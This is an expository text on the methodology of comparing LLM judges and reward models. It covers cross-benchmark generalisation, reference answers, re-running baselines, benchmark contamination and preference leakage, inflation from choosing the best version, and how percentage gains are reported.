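Developers of trained judges often introduce them with results on a test set they built themselves, using the same kind of questions and labels as the training data. Huang and colleagues tested four such judges on each other's test sets and on independent benchmarks. The table shows accuracy for GPT-4 and the three judges that compare pairs of answers. The last column shows accuracy on the largest group of misleading pairs in LLMBar, those built from a similar instruction.

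| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | MT-Bench | LLMBar, ordinary | LLMBar, similar instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 48.7% | 62.0% | 23.1% |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 55.2% | 59.0% | 16.5% |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 51.7% | 70.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 66.9% | 93.5% | 64.2% |

JudgeLM trails GPT-4 by 2 points on its own test, 8 on PandaLM's, 18 on MT-Bench and 41 on the misleading pairs. GPT-4 wrote the labels for JudgeLM's test, so the score there measures how well JudgeLM imitates GPT-4. Like JudgeLM, Prometheus did best on its own test, where its grades correlated more strongly with the labels than GPT-4's did (0.86 against 0.74).

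Huang and colleagues concluded that training had turned these judges into classifiers for one task. As evidence, they trained DeBERTa, a small model that outputs only a label, on the same kind of data. It scored 72.3% on PandaLM's test, higher than PandaLM did. The trained judges had also largely stopped adapting to new prompts. When Huang and colleagues told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before the verdict, both kept using their old output format.

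Results from later judges weaken this conclusion. On JudgeBench, Skywork's 2024 judges beat the Llama models they came from by 12.6 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.1 at 70 billion. In *ReIFE*, a trained judge called OffsetBias averaged 80.7% on the four test sets, and its base model averaged 62.1%. So training can produce a judge that does well on tests other people built.

Prometheus 2, a successor to Prometheus, averaged 65.2% in the same study, while its base model, Mixtral, averaged 70.3%. Prometheus 2 was 3 points better on MT-Bench but almost 22 points worse on LLMBar's misleading pairs, so testing only on MT-Bench would have shown a gain over Mixtral.

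### Reference answers and rubrics

The information given to a judge can matter more than the choice of judge. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) had six models answer 200 questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning, and people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Financial professionals wrote the 160 finance questions and their solutions, and marked the models' answers to them. Five of the models then judged pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, with no reference answer, with one they had written themselves, or with one written by a person. The table gives Cohen's kappa with the human labels, separately for questions the judge had itself answered correctly and those it had got wrong.

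| Judge and reference | Questions it got right | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, its own | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o, a person's | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, its own | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, a person's | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The small Qwen model can judge better than GPT-4o when only Qwen's prompt includes a human-written solution. A group that gave a solution to its new small judge but not to the baseline could report beating a far stronger model, even though the gain came from the solution. A solution the judge writes itself helps unless it is wrong, in which case it makes the judgment worse. Prompts such as Arena-Hard, which ask the judge to write its own solution, are therefore risky on hard questions, where that solution is more likely to be wrong.

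Both judges must also be given the same references. On a subset of questions, kappa averaged 0.69 with a human reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. References can also be wrong by accident. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 solutions that come with 40 MT-Bench questions and found wrong answers or faulty reasoning in 15. Two groups that both report "reference-guided" scores on MT-Bench may therefore have given their judges different references, if only one group corrected these solutions.

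The advice to supply a reference may not always hold for newer models. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) covers 3,808 cases in which an AI agent had to call software tools in the right sequence. Seeing the correct sequence lowered agreement with the benchmark's labels by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because these judges relied on it too rigidly. Detailed rubrics raised agreement by up to 6.5 points, but not for every combination of judge and agent. Judging tool calls is very different from marking finance questions, so these results don't overturn the earlier one. But a tester can't assume that extra information helps every judge, and should try the baseline with and without it.

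### Copying a published score or running the judge again

Copying a published score requires no new runs, and the people who built the earlier judge probably ran it well. Copying is also the only option when they have released neither the model nor a service that runs it. But the copied score was produced under their rules for order, ties and prompts, which may differ from the new group's. The verdicts on individual items usually aren't published with the score, so the new group can't count discordant items or run a paired test.

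Running the earlier judge again solves both problems, but a group may spend months on its own judge and only an afternoon on the baseline. As the Prometheus example shows, a wrong format or a short output limit can lower the baseline's score by more than the announced gain, and the group has little incentive to look for the mistake.

Running the earlier judge twice is safest. The group first runs it under the published conditions and checks that it gets roughly the published score. If the items and model are the same, the two scores should differ by no more than the judge's usual variation between runs. The group then tests both judges under the same conditions and reports that comparison. If the first run scores well below the published result, something is probably wrong with the set-up, and the second run can't be trusted either. If the group has only a copied score for the earlier judge,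 that score belongs in a separate row with its conditions beside it.

### JudgePanel against earlier judges

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, tested a new judge on four benchmarks and reran the earlier judges under one scoring rule. To build the judge, they started with a panel of large models that judge a pair of answers independently, discuss any disagreement and settle on a verdict. They kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched a human vote, then trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to write out such a discussion by itself before giving a verdict. A second training stage used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, productive discussion, efficiency and the right format.

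The table compares this judge with the best of eight specialised judges and with DeepSeek-R1-70B, the strongest of four general models in the study. The best specialised judge is Skywork-Critic-70B on JudgeBench, Think-J-32B on RM-Bench and Self-Taught-Eval-70B on the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | JudgePanel | Best specialised judge | Lead | DeepSeek-R1-70B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
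| JudgeBench | 74.5% | 65.8% | 8.6 | 67.1% | 7.4 |
| RewardBench | 91.3% | 90.5% | 0.8 | 89.9% | 1.5 |
| RM-Bench | 87.5% | 79.8% | 7.7 | 85.2% | 2.4 |
| PPE, preference | 45.6% | 41.7% | 3.9 | 42.9% | 2.7 |

The lead of 0.8 points on RewardBench is 24 verdicts out of 2,985. If the two judges' errors were unrelated, *z* would be 1.1, which is far from significant. The lead could be significant in a paired test only if the judges disagreed on at most about 150 pairs, which would require them to share around 70% of their errors. The lead on JudgeBench is about 54 verdicts out of 620, and *z* is 3.3 even if the errors were unrelated, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

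On RM-Bench, the choice of comparison model matters most. JudgePanel's lead shrinks from 7.7 points to 2.4 when it is compared with a general reasoning model not trained specifically to judge.

When judges are scored on both-order accuracy, JudgePanel's lead over Skywork-Critic on JudgeBench grows to 13.3 points (68.0% against 54.7%), because JudgePanel's verdicts change less often when the two answers are swapped. Its lead over the next-best judges falls to 0.27 points, or eight verdicts, on RewardBench and to 0.3 points on PPE. Qian and colleagues give both-order results only for selected judges, and they leave out Think-J, which is close to JudgePanel on RewardBench.

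JudgePanel's both-order accuracy on RM-Bench, 89.5%, looks like an error because it is higher than its ordinary accuracy of 87.5%. Any pair that a judge gets right in both orders is also right in a single order, so both-order accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy on the same pairs. It could come out slightly higher if the two figures excluded different unreadable outputs. That is unlikely to explain this gap, because the printed flip rate of 10.2% would put the average accuracy over the two orders at 94.6%.

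### Scores that don't match other papers

All of JudgePanel's scores leave out unreadable outputs. Qian and colleagues apply this rule to every judge but don't report how many outputs they excluded for each one. A judge that writes a whole discussion is more likely to hit a length limit than one that gives a short verdict, and under this rule such failures would not lower its score.

Qian and colleagues' test sets also differ from those in other papers. They use the larger JudgeBench set, which has 620 pairs. Their RM-Bench set has 3,981 comparisons, or three per prompt, while the full benchmark has nine per prompt. For RewardBench, they count every pair equally, whereas the public ranking averages the scores of four sections.

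The largest mismatch is on PPE. Qian and colleagues report scores below 47% for every judge on PPE's human votes, while Frick and colleagues measured 67.7% for GPT-4o. Random guessing gets 50% when every vote has a winner, but Qian and colleagues probably kept the tied votes, which Frick and colleagues leave out. If a third of the votes are ties and a judge never declares one, matching 67% of the remaining votes gives a score of about 45%. If Qian and colleagues did keep the ties, the judges are not worse than chance, and their scores depend partly on how often they declare a tie.

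This mismatch is also a good reason not to copy published scores into JudgePanel's table. Qian and colleagues leave out J1, the judge trained by Whitehouse and colleagues, because neither its code nor its model is public. J1's published score on the PPE votes is 66.3%, more than 20 points above JudgePanel's 45.6%, but the different scoring could easily explain that gap.

Readers can check two of the re-run baselines against other people's results. One is Skywork-Critic-70B, which scored 57.4% when Tan and colleagues tested it on 350 pairs in both orders. Qian and colleagues' both-order figure of 54.7% on 620 pairs is consistent with that, since it implies about 51% on the 270 added pairs, which are harder. If Qian and colleagues had copied the 57.4% and compared it with their own 74.5%, their lead would have been 17 points, about twice the 8.6 they report.

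The other check is less reassuring. Llama 3.3 70B scored 84.5% on RewardBench in Qian and colleagues' run and 89.2% in Norman and colleagues' run. The prompt, the handling of unreadable outputs or both could explain the 4.7-point difference, which is almost six times JudgePanel's lead over the best specialised judge on that benchmark. If Qian and colleagues' set-up lowered the other judges' scores by even a fifth as much, JudgePanel would have no lead there.

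### JudgePanel against its own base model

The comparison with untrained Qwen3-14B is better evidence about the method, because the base model is the same. Training raised the score from 86.2% to 91.3% on RewardBench and from 72.3% to 87.5% on RM-Bench. The same method raised Qwen3-32B's scores by 4.0 and 14.7 points, so the gains aren't limited to the 14B model.

Qian and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B in simpler ways, which helps to show which part of the method matters.

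| Version of Qwen3-14B | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.2% | 72.3% |
| Trained on labels only | 87.8% | 76.3% |
| Trained on one model's reasoning | 88.1% | 77.6% |
| Trained on independent opinions and a majority vote | 88.5% | 78.6% |
| Trained on panel discussions | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| Panel discussions, then reinforcement learning | 91.3% | 87.5% |

Replacing the majority vote with a discussion adds 1.0 point on RewardBench, a fifth of the total gain, and 5.2 points on RM-Bench, a third of the total gain. The rest comes from ordinary training on judgments and from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning doesn't always help, since a standard algorithm with fixed reward weights lowered the RewardBench score to 87.5%, below the version with no reinforcement learning.

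There is no such comparison for JudgeBench, where JudgePanel's lead over earlier judges is most convincing. Several of those judges are built on older Llama models. In Norman and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of JudgePanel's base model, scored 64.5% on the original 350 pairs with no training as a judge and its reasoning switched off. Qwen3-14B might therefore have matched Skywork-Critic's 65.8% before any such training. If so, the lead would still matter to someone choosing a judge, but it would be weak evidence that panel discussions are better training material than Skywork's data.

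The judges also used different amounts of computation. JudgePanel took 1.5 minutes for 100 verdicts and Think-J took 1.0, although Think-J is more than twice JudgePanel's size. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that JudgePanel's outputs are longer and consider its accuracy worth the extra time. They could have tested this by giving untrained Qwen3-14B and Think-J the same extra time, for instance to take a majority vote over several verdicts.

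A tuned version of JudgePanel scores higher than the untuned one on all four benchmarks, with 77.9% on JudgeBench and 93.3% on RewardBench. Qian and colleagues tuned the judge separately for each benchmark on 200 to 500 examples from related datasets, so the four scores come from four different judges. None of the earlier judges was tuned this way. Qian and colleagues point out that any model could be, and they report both sets of results, so readers can use the untuned version for the comparison. They don't name the related datasets, so readers can't check how closely the tuning examples resemble the test items.

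The comparison also omits stronger general models. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 general models, and 14 scored above 74.5% on JudgeBench without any training as judges, including the open model GPT-oss 120B at 85.4%. Their 350 pairs are somewhat easier than the 620, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but that alone can't explain an 11-point gap. JudgePanel's results support a claim about small judges that are cheap to run, but they don't show that it is the most accurate judge available.

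## Training on the test's data and choosing on its results

A new judge can win an otherwise fair comparison without being better at judging if the test influenced how its developers built it. The training data may contain items from the test or come from the same source. The training labels may come from a model related to the ones the judge assesses. Or the developers may try several versions of the judge and keep the one with the highest test score. Researchers call overlap between training and test data "leakage." Choosing a version by its test score inflates the result even when the training data is clean.

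### RewardBench prompts in public training data

In October 2024, Skywork's reward models held first and seventh place on RewardBench. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe training the models on about 80,000 answer pairs from public datasets. RewardBench's maintainers then told the team that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the benchmark's.

Nathan Lambert, one of the maintainers, explains the search in an online note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. A program flags any training prompt that shares an n-gram, here a run of 7 to 13 consecutive words, with a test prompt. It found matches for 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 items, including 530 in the Reasoning section, or 37% of that section.

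Lambert calls the overlap unintentional. It came mainly from Magpie Ultra, a dataset whose questions Llama 3.1 405B generated when given an empty conversation. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the test prompts and that the model reproduced them. Overlap can also occur when a benchmark takes prompts from training data. Some LLMBar prompts in RewardBench, for example, came from Alpaca, a popular training set.

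The maintainers published the matching prompts and a cleaned copy of the training data, and flagged leaderboard models that they knew were trained on the original. Liu and colleagues ran the same program on two other datasets used to train many open reward models, including several top-ranked ones.

| Training dataset | RewardBench items with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
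| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Skywork 80K, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned | 460 | 445 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

Skywork's cleaned version leaves out 4,957 pairs, all from Magpie Ultra. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) therefore describes the retrained 8B model's RewardBench score as decontaminated. However, 460 test items still have a match elsewhere in the data. Liu and colleagues think these matches are probably harmless. Some may be stock phrases, since seven consecutive words count as a match.

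After retraining on the cleaned data, the 8B model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model's from 93.8 to 94.3. Both improved on Reasoning, where most of the matches had been. Removing every matching pair gave almost the same results. One possible reason the scores didn't fall is that the program compares only prompts. Llama wrote the training answers and another reward model chose between them, so memorising these pairs would not teach a model which of RewardBench's answers was right.

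The retraining is an imperfect test, though, because the Magpie Ultra pairs had another fault. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that the rejected answers in these pairs all contained a formatting marker that the accepted answers lacked. A model could learn to look for the marker instead of judging the answers. Removing nearly 5,000 such pairs may have improved the training enough to hide any loss from removing the overlap.

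### Testing for leakage without the training data

An n-gram search needs the training data, which many developers keep private. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents reward models trained on 26 million selected pairs. An experimental version, called 40M, was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, and reached 96.0% on RM-Bench and 83.4% on JudgeBench. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang doubted that a small model that scores answers without reasoning could do so well, but had no access to the data.

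Wang instead edited JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions, which include an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen option five times, as in KKKKK. Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the chatbot's answers. The answers still stated the chosen option, so the correct verdicts stayed the same.

| Skywork reward model | Original items | Edited items | Drop |
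|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 points |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 points |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original data | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cleaned data | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 points |

The 40M version lost about 21 correct verdicts, while the others lost seven to nine, and it fell behind the version trained on less data. It had probably learned something specific to the format of these questions. Other training questions with the same instruction could have had this effect, so the result doesn't prove that Skywork trained on JudgeBench. Wang also treats it as suggestive rather than conclusive.

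### Training and test data from the same source

Training data can give a judge an advantage on a test even if the two share no items. If the same chatbots wrote the answers in both, the judge can learn which chatbots usually win, and if the same person or model labelled both, it can learn that labeller's tastes. A search for duplicates can't detect either advantage. Checking for them requires another test, built by unrelated people, and a much smaller lead over earlier judges on that test is a warning sign.

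PandaLM's training and test sets are partly separate. They contain different questions, and Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label the 300,000 training pairs but had people label the test pairs. But the same five tuned models wrote the answers in both sets.

The training and test sets are much closer in *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023). The researchers collected 105,000 questions, drew answers from the same pool for all of them, had GPT-4 judge the pairs and set aside 5,000 for testing. They rechecked the test labels by hand, but their main results still measure agreement with GPT-4. They write that JudgeLM agrees with GPT-4 over 90% of the time, more than the 82% agreement between people on MT-Bench. These figures aren't comparable, because imitating one model on data similar to the training data is easier than predicting the votes of different people.

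Huang and colleagues, who found that JudgeLM falls behind GPT-4 on unrelated material, also trained three judges of their own, two from Vicuna and one from the much smaller DeBERTa. The three judges' verdicts agreed closely with one another (F1 of 0.83 to 0.85) but much less with GPT-4's (about 0.65). The training data seems to affect what such judges learn more than the base model does.

Some studies train on part of the benchmark. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses the first 130 items of each RewardBench category for training and the rest for testing. The baselines also got their examples from those 130 items, so the comparison within the study is fair. However, the scores aren't comparable to those of models that never trained on RewardBench.

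Training and test data from the same source can even share answer formatting. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the right answer often has its final result in a box, while the wrong one has it after an "Answer" heading. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* that this difference in format favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4.

### FairJudge and the reuse of older test sets

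The PandaLM and JudgeLM sets are still in use. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on data built from JudgeLM's records and tested it on three main sets: PandaLM's, JudgeLM's and 1,000 new items they sampled from the same records. They made sure no item was in both the training and test sets. People checked the new test items for structural faults and leakage but didn't relabel them, so the labels apparently still derive from GPT-4. Yang and colleagues also tested the judge on RewardBench, which has no such link to the training data.

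| Test set | FairJudge-8B | Its base model, untrained | JudgeLM-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | 76.8% | 69.6% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| JudgeLM | 78.8% | 73.8% | 78.0% | 72.0% |
| FairJudge's own | 71.5% | 66.4% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| RewardBench | 84.8% | 82.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

JudgeLM-7B's results show how much better a judge can do when the test data comes from a familiar source. It beats the far larger DeepSeek-V3 by nearly 14 points on FairJudge's own test set but trails it by 37 points on RewardBench. JudgeLM-7B may have trained on some of FairJudge's test items, because Yang and colleagues sampled from 100,000 JudgeLM records, the same number as in JudgeLM's training set.

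The evidence on FairJudge is more favourable. Its gain over its base model is largest on PandaLM, where people wrote the labels, so its training did more than teach it to imitate GPT-4. The gain on RewardBench is only 2.7 points, but the base model already scored 82.1% there, which left less room to improve. The comparison with earlier judges is less convincing. FairJudge leads JudgeLM-7B by 0.8 points on JudgeLM's test, but Huang and colleagues measured JudgeLM-7B at 82.4% on that test, which would put JudgeLM-7B 3.6 points ahead.

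### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when one language model produces training data for a chatbot and then judges that chatbot. The chatbot picks up some of the model's style, so the model may score it too highly. A judge's measured accuracy can also rise if the labels it is tested against come from a related model with similar preferences, because the two will agree more often.

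GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions of these models that had not been trained as assistants, because that training could have introduced other models' styles. The judges then compared the trained copies, or students, two at a time on 1,305 questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

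The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as the judge. Let WR(*i*, *j*) be the win rate that judge *j* gives the student of model *i*, and let AVG(*i*, *j*) be the average of WR(*i*, *i*) and WR(*i*, *j*). For two models *i* and *j*, the score is

½ × [(WR(*i*, *i*) − AVG(*i*, *j*)) / AVG(*i*, *j*) + (WR(*j*, *j*) − AVG(*j*, *i*)) / AVG(*j*, *i*)].

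If each student wins 60% of comparisons with its own teacher as the judge and 40% with the other, the score is 20%.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the high scores involve Gemini. The measure compares GPT-4o and Llama only with each other, so their near-zero scores don't show that these judges are neutral. If both judges favoured the style of both students, the score would still be close to zero.

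For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage depended on how closely the judge and the teacher were related. The leakage score was 19.3% or 22.3% when the teacher was a student of the judge, and 8.9% when the judge was a closely related model, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it was 2.8%. Leakage was also lower, at 5.2%, when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers they had not written, which suggests that a student picks up less of a teacher's preferences from its choices than from its answers.

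The three judges did no better than guessing when asked whether they recognised their students' answers, so asking them doesn't reveal the bias. A small classifier, however, correctly identified which of the three teachers had trained the writer of an answer 82.4% of the time. In a separate run, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, so much of the bias seems to come from style.

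Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on human-labelled pairs in which a related chatbot, such as Vicuna, had written one answer. They measured how often GPT-4 chose the related chatbot's answer when humans preferred the other one, and how often it chose the other answer when humans preferred the related chatbot's. The first rate was 17.8 percentage points higher. Warning GPT-4 about the bias in the prompt didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a held-out set reduced the difference to 7.3 points. The test had no unrelated judge for comparison, so part of the original difference may reflect a preference for these chatbots' style that unrelated judges would share.

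### Choosing the best of ten versions

Suppose a research group tests ten versions of its judge, with different prompts or from different stages of training, on the same 350 pairs. All ten have a true accuracy of 67%, so each measured score has a standard error of 2.5 points. By chance, some versions score above 67% and some below, and the group reports the highest.

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the chance that all *k* scores are less than *x* standard errors above the true value is Φ(*x*)ᵏ, where Φ(*x*) is the same chance for one score. Averaging over this distribution gives the expected position of the highest score, in standard errors:

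*m*ₖ = ∫ *x* · *k* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ᵏ⁻¹ d*x*,

where φ is the normal density. For ten versions, *m*ₖ is 1.54, so the best version is expected to look about 3.9 points better than it is. In the invented example, that is almost two thirds of the new judge's 6-point lead.

Real versions of one judge mostly succeed and fail on the same items, which reduces the inflation, because only the luck that they don't share affects which one comes first. With a correlation of *ρ* between the scores, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *ρ*). If any two versions are discordant on a share *d* of the *n* items, the inflation is

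*m*ₖ × √(*d* / 2*n*).

| Versions tried | Inflation if independent | Inflation if any two are discordant on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 2.9 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 3.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 4.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 6.3 points | 3.0 points |

Picking the top scorer is still sensible if some versions really are better. But the group can't use the score it based that choice on as an estimate of accuracy.

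Developers rarely report how many versions they tried, so readers usually can't calculate the inflation. Liu and colleagues were unusually open about possible overfitting. After their first release, they kept refining their training data and raised their RewardBench score from 93.8 to 96.8, but they held the new models back and wrote that they couldn't tell whether the high scores reflected overfitting. Such overfitting might also explain why Frick and colleagues found that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce less popular chatbots when used in training.

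A benchmark that didn't exist during development can help detect the problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tracks the average score on six benchmarks during the selection of training data, but leaves out RewardBench 2, which appeared later. The Llama 8B model without the recycled pairs beats an earlier 70B reward model, INF-ORM, by 17.4 points on RM-Bench, one of the six, and by 7.6 on RewardBench 2. The smaller lead on RewardBench 2 is only weak evidence of overfitting, because the two benchmarks differ in format and difficulty, but it does show that the improvement extends to new items.

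Some choices of this kind do little harm. Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each LLM judge on RewardBench 2 and reported the better score. If the two prompts are equally good, reporting the better score adds at most about 0.6 points. Huang and colleagues searched for the best cut-off for turning two trained judges' grades into yes-or-no verdicts. If they searched on the test items, this gave the trained judges an advantage, but those judges still did worse than GPT-4.

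Wu and colleagues avoided tuning their judge to each benchmark. The judge gives a quick verdict and reasons at length only when two measures of confidence fall below their thresholds. They set each threshold to the measure's average on training items that the judge got right, and used the same thresholds on all three benchmarks. A search for the best thresholds on RewardBench gave only a slightly different result, so tuning on the test would have gained little.

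### Remedies and their limits

A group can avoid selection effects by splitting its human labels before testing any judge. With 350 pairs, it could choose among versions on 175 and report the score on the other 175. The reported score would be free of selection bias, but its standard error would rise from 2.5 to 3.6 points. If the group changes its judge after a disappointing result and tests again on the second half, it is choosing on those items too. A random split also doesn't remove the advantage of a judge trained on data from the same source as the test, because both halves come from the same chatbots and labellers.

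Using new prompts keeps a benchmark from reusing items that judges may already have trained on. Malik and colleagues compared nine reward model benchmarks and found unseen prompts in only two, their own RewardBench 2 and the human votes in PPE. They also checked their prompts for overlap with twenty common chatbot tests. But once a benchmark is public, its prompts can enter later training data, as those from the original RewardBench did.

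Keeping the test private prevents this for longer, and Zhilin Wang recommends it for some benchmarks, but outsiders then can't check the test for wrong labels or flaws such as the boxed answers in RewardBench. If the judge runs on its developer's servers, the tester also has to send the test items there. Wang also suggests that leaderboards show whether a model's training data is public. Flagging only known contamination gives developers a reason to hide their data.

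N-gram searches take little compute but miss paraphrased questions and multiple-choice questions with reordered options. An embedding check can catch many of these. It turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for pairs with similar numbers. However, the tester has to decide how similar is too similar, and two different questions on one topic may look like copies. Neither method detects a shared source or a related labelling model.

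Developers can also freeze the judge before the test. They record the model version, prompt, thresholds and rules for reading verdicts, run the test once and report the result whatever it is. With a hosted model, they need to use a dated release. Freezing the judge prevents developers from choosing a version by its results on the new test, but it doesn't help if the model has already learned some of the test items.

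## The arithmetic of percentage improvements

Even after a fair test on clean data, a research group can report the same two scores as very different gains. In the invented example, the new judge is right on 245 of 350 pairs (70%) and the earlier one on 224 (64%). The group could truthfully report a gain of 6 percentage points, or of 9.4%, 16.7%, 24% or 43%.

### Five ways to express six points

The table gives the formula for each figure and applies it to three gains of the same size. Chance is 50%. The ceiling is 89%, the estimated score of a perfect judge on votes as noisy as MT-Bench's.

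| Measure | Formula | 64% to 70% | 52% to 58% | 90% to 96% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | new − old | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Relative gain | (new − old) / old | 9.4% | 11.5% | 6.7% |
| Error reduction | (new − old) / (100 − old) | 16.7% | 12.5% | 60% |
| Gain above chance | (new − old) / (old − chance) | 43% | 300% | 15% |
| Share of the ceiling gap | (new − old) / (ceiling − old) | 24% | 16% | none, since 90% is above the ceiling |

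A gain in percentage points is the number of additional correct verdicts per 100, so a 6-point gain should mean about 600 more correct verdicts on 10,000 similar pairs. But it doesn't show where the judge started. Going from 52% to 58% takes a judge from near chance to weak, while going from 90% to 96% removes more than half of its remaining errors.

Relative gain is rarely useful for judges, because guessing gets half of the pairs right. The same gain in points also becomes a larger relative gain when the baseline is low. On JudgeBench, where Whitehouse and colleagues required the right verdict in both orders, their small J1 judge scored 42.0% and the EvalPlanner judge of the same size scored 30.2%. The difference is 11.8 points, but the relative gain is 39%. Readers can also mistake "9.4% better" for a rise from 64% to 73.4%, when it means a rise from 64% to 70%.

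Error reduction matters most to someone who has to deal with each mistake. The new judge makes 105 errors, compared with 126 for the earlier one. But when accuracy is near 100%, this measure makes tiny differences look large. A judge that makes two errors on 350 pairs instead of four has halved its errors, but a difference of two verdicts could easily be due to chance. Some of the counted errors may also be mistakes in the human labels, which no judge can fix.

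Gain above chance measures how much further the new judge is from guessing than the baseline is. With two equally common labels, it equals the relative gain in Cohen's kappa, which rises from 0.28 to 0.40 in the example. The measure becomes meaningless when the baseline is close to chance. A judge that scores 52% on 350 pairs is 2 points above chance with a standard error of 2.7, so the 300% in the table comes from dividing by a margin whose true value could be zero. The chance level also has to fit the scoring rule. If 64% and 70% were both-order accuracies, chance would be 25% and the gain above chance only 15%.

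The share of the ceiling gap adjusts error reduction for wrong labels. Random label errors shrink the gain and the distance to the ceiling by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The judges' estimated true accuracies, 67.8% and 75.4%, give the same share, since the 7.6-point gain is 24% of the 32.2 points the earlier judge lacks. But the ceiling is uncertain, and for the same human agreement it could be as low as 81%, which would raise the share to 35%. On a test with reliable automatic checks, the ceiling is close to 100% and the share falls back to about 17%.

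### Averages over subsets

Many benchmark scores are averages over categories, and the weights affect the size of a gain. Suppose a new judge gains 10 points on JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs and nothing in the other three categories. Coding makes up 12% of the benchmark's 350 pairs, so the overall gain is 1.2 points if every pair counts equally. If the four categories count equally instead, coding's weight rises to 25% and the overall gain to 2.5 points.

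The weights can also decide which judge leads. Tan and colleagues count every pair equally, and in their results Skywork's 70-billion-parameter judge beats GPT-4o by 57.4% to 56.6%. If each category counted equally instead, GPT-4o would win by 59.8% to 57.9%. Skywork's judge is right on eight more knowledge pairs and GPT-4o on five more coding pairs, but under equal category weights a coding pair counts nearly four times as much as a knowledge pair.

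RewardBench has a more complicated rule. Lambert and colleagues count prompts equally within most sections, but in Reasoning they give the mathematics pairs extra weight so that mathematics and code count the same. Their original score also includes a fifth section, Prior Sets, made up of older preference test sets. It gets half weight because these sets are noisy and their tasks loosely defined:

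score = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + ½ Prior Sets) / 4.5.

One reward model built on Mistral 7B scores 76.9 by this formula and 77.3 without Prior Sets. Later papers often use only the four main sections, so their totals can differ from the original totals even when the verdicts are the same.

Recalculating an average from its parts is a quick way to check a claim. *RM-R1*, a 2025 paper on reward models that reason before they judge, reports a RewardBench score of 92.9 for its 32-billion-parameter Qwen-Instruct version. That score is just above the 92.7 of an earlier 70-billion-parameter judge and supports a claim to the best result of any text-writing reward model. But the version's four section scores (95.3, 83.1, 91.9 and 95.2) average 91.4, which would put it behind the earlier judge. The earlier judge's reported score does equal the average of its section scores.

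Averages across benchmarks raise another problem when the chance levels differ. A gain of 10 points covers a fifth of the distance from chance to perfection on pairs, but only 13% of it on sets of four answers. Suppose judge A scores 80% on pairs and 60% on sets of four, and judge B scores 75% and 66%. B has the higher plain average, 70.5% against 70%. Rescaling each score with

(accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

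puts A ahead, 53.3% to 52.3%. Neither average is the correct one, but a lead that depends on this choice is too small to support a headline.

In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues use accuracy for five of the six subjects but score Ties, whose questions have several right answers, differently. A model earns credit on Ties for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers wider than the spread among the right ones. Ties has only 102 items, 5.5% of the prompts, but a gain of 12 points on it adds 2 points to the final score.

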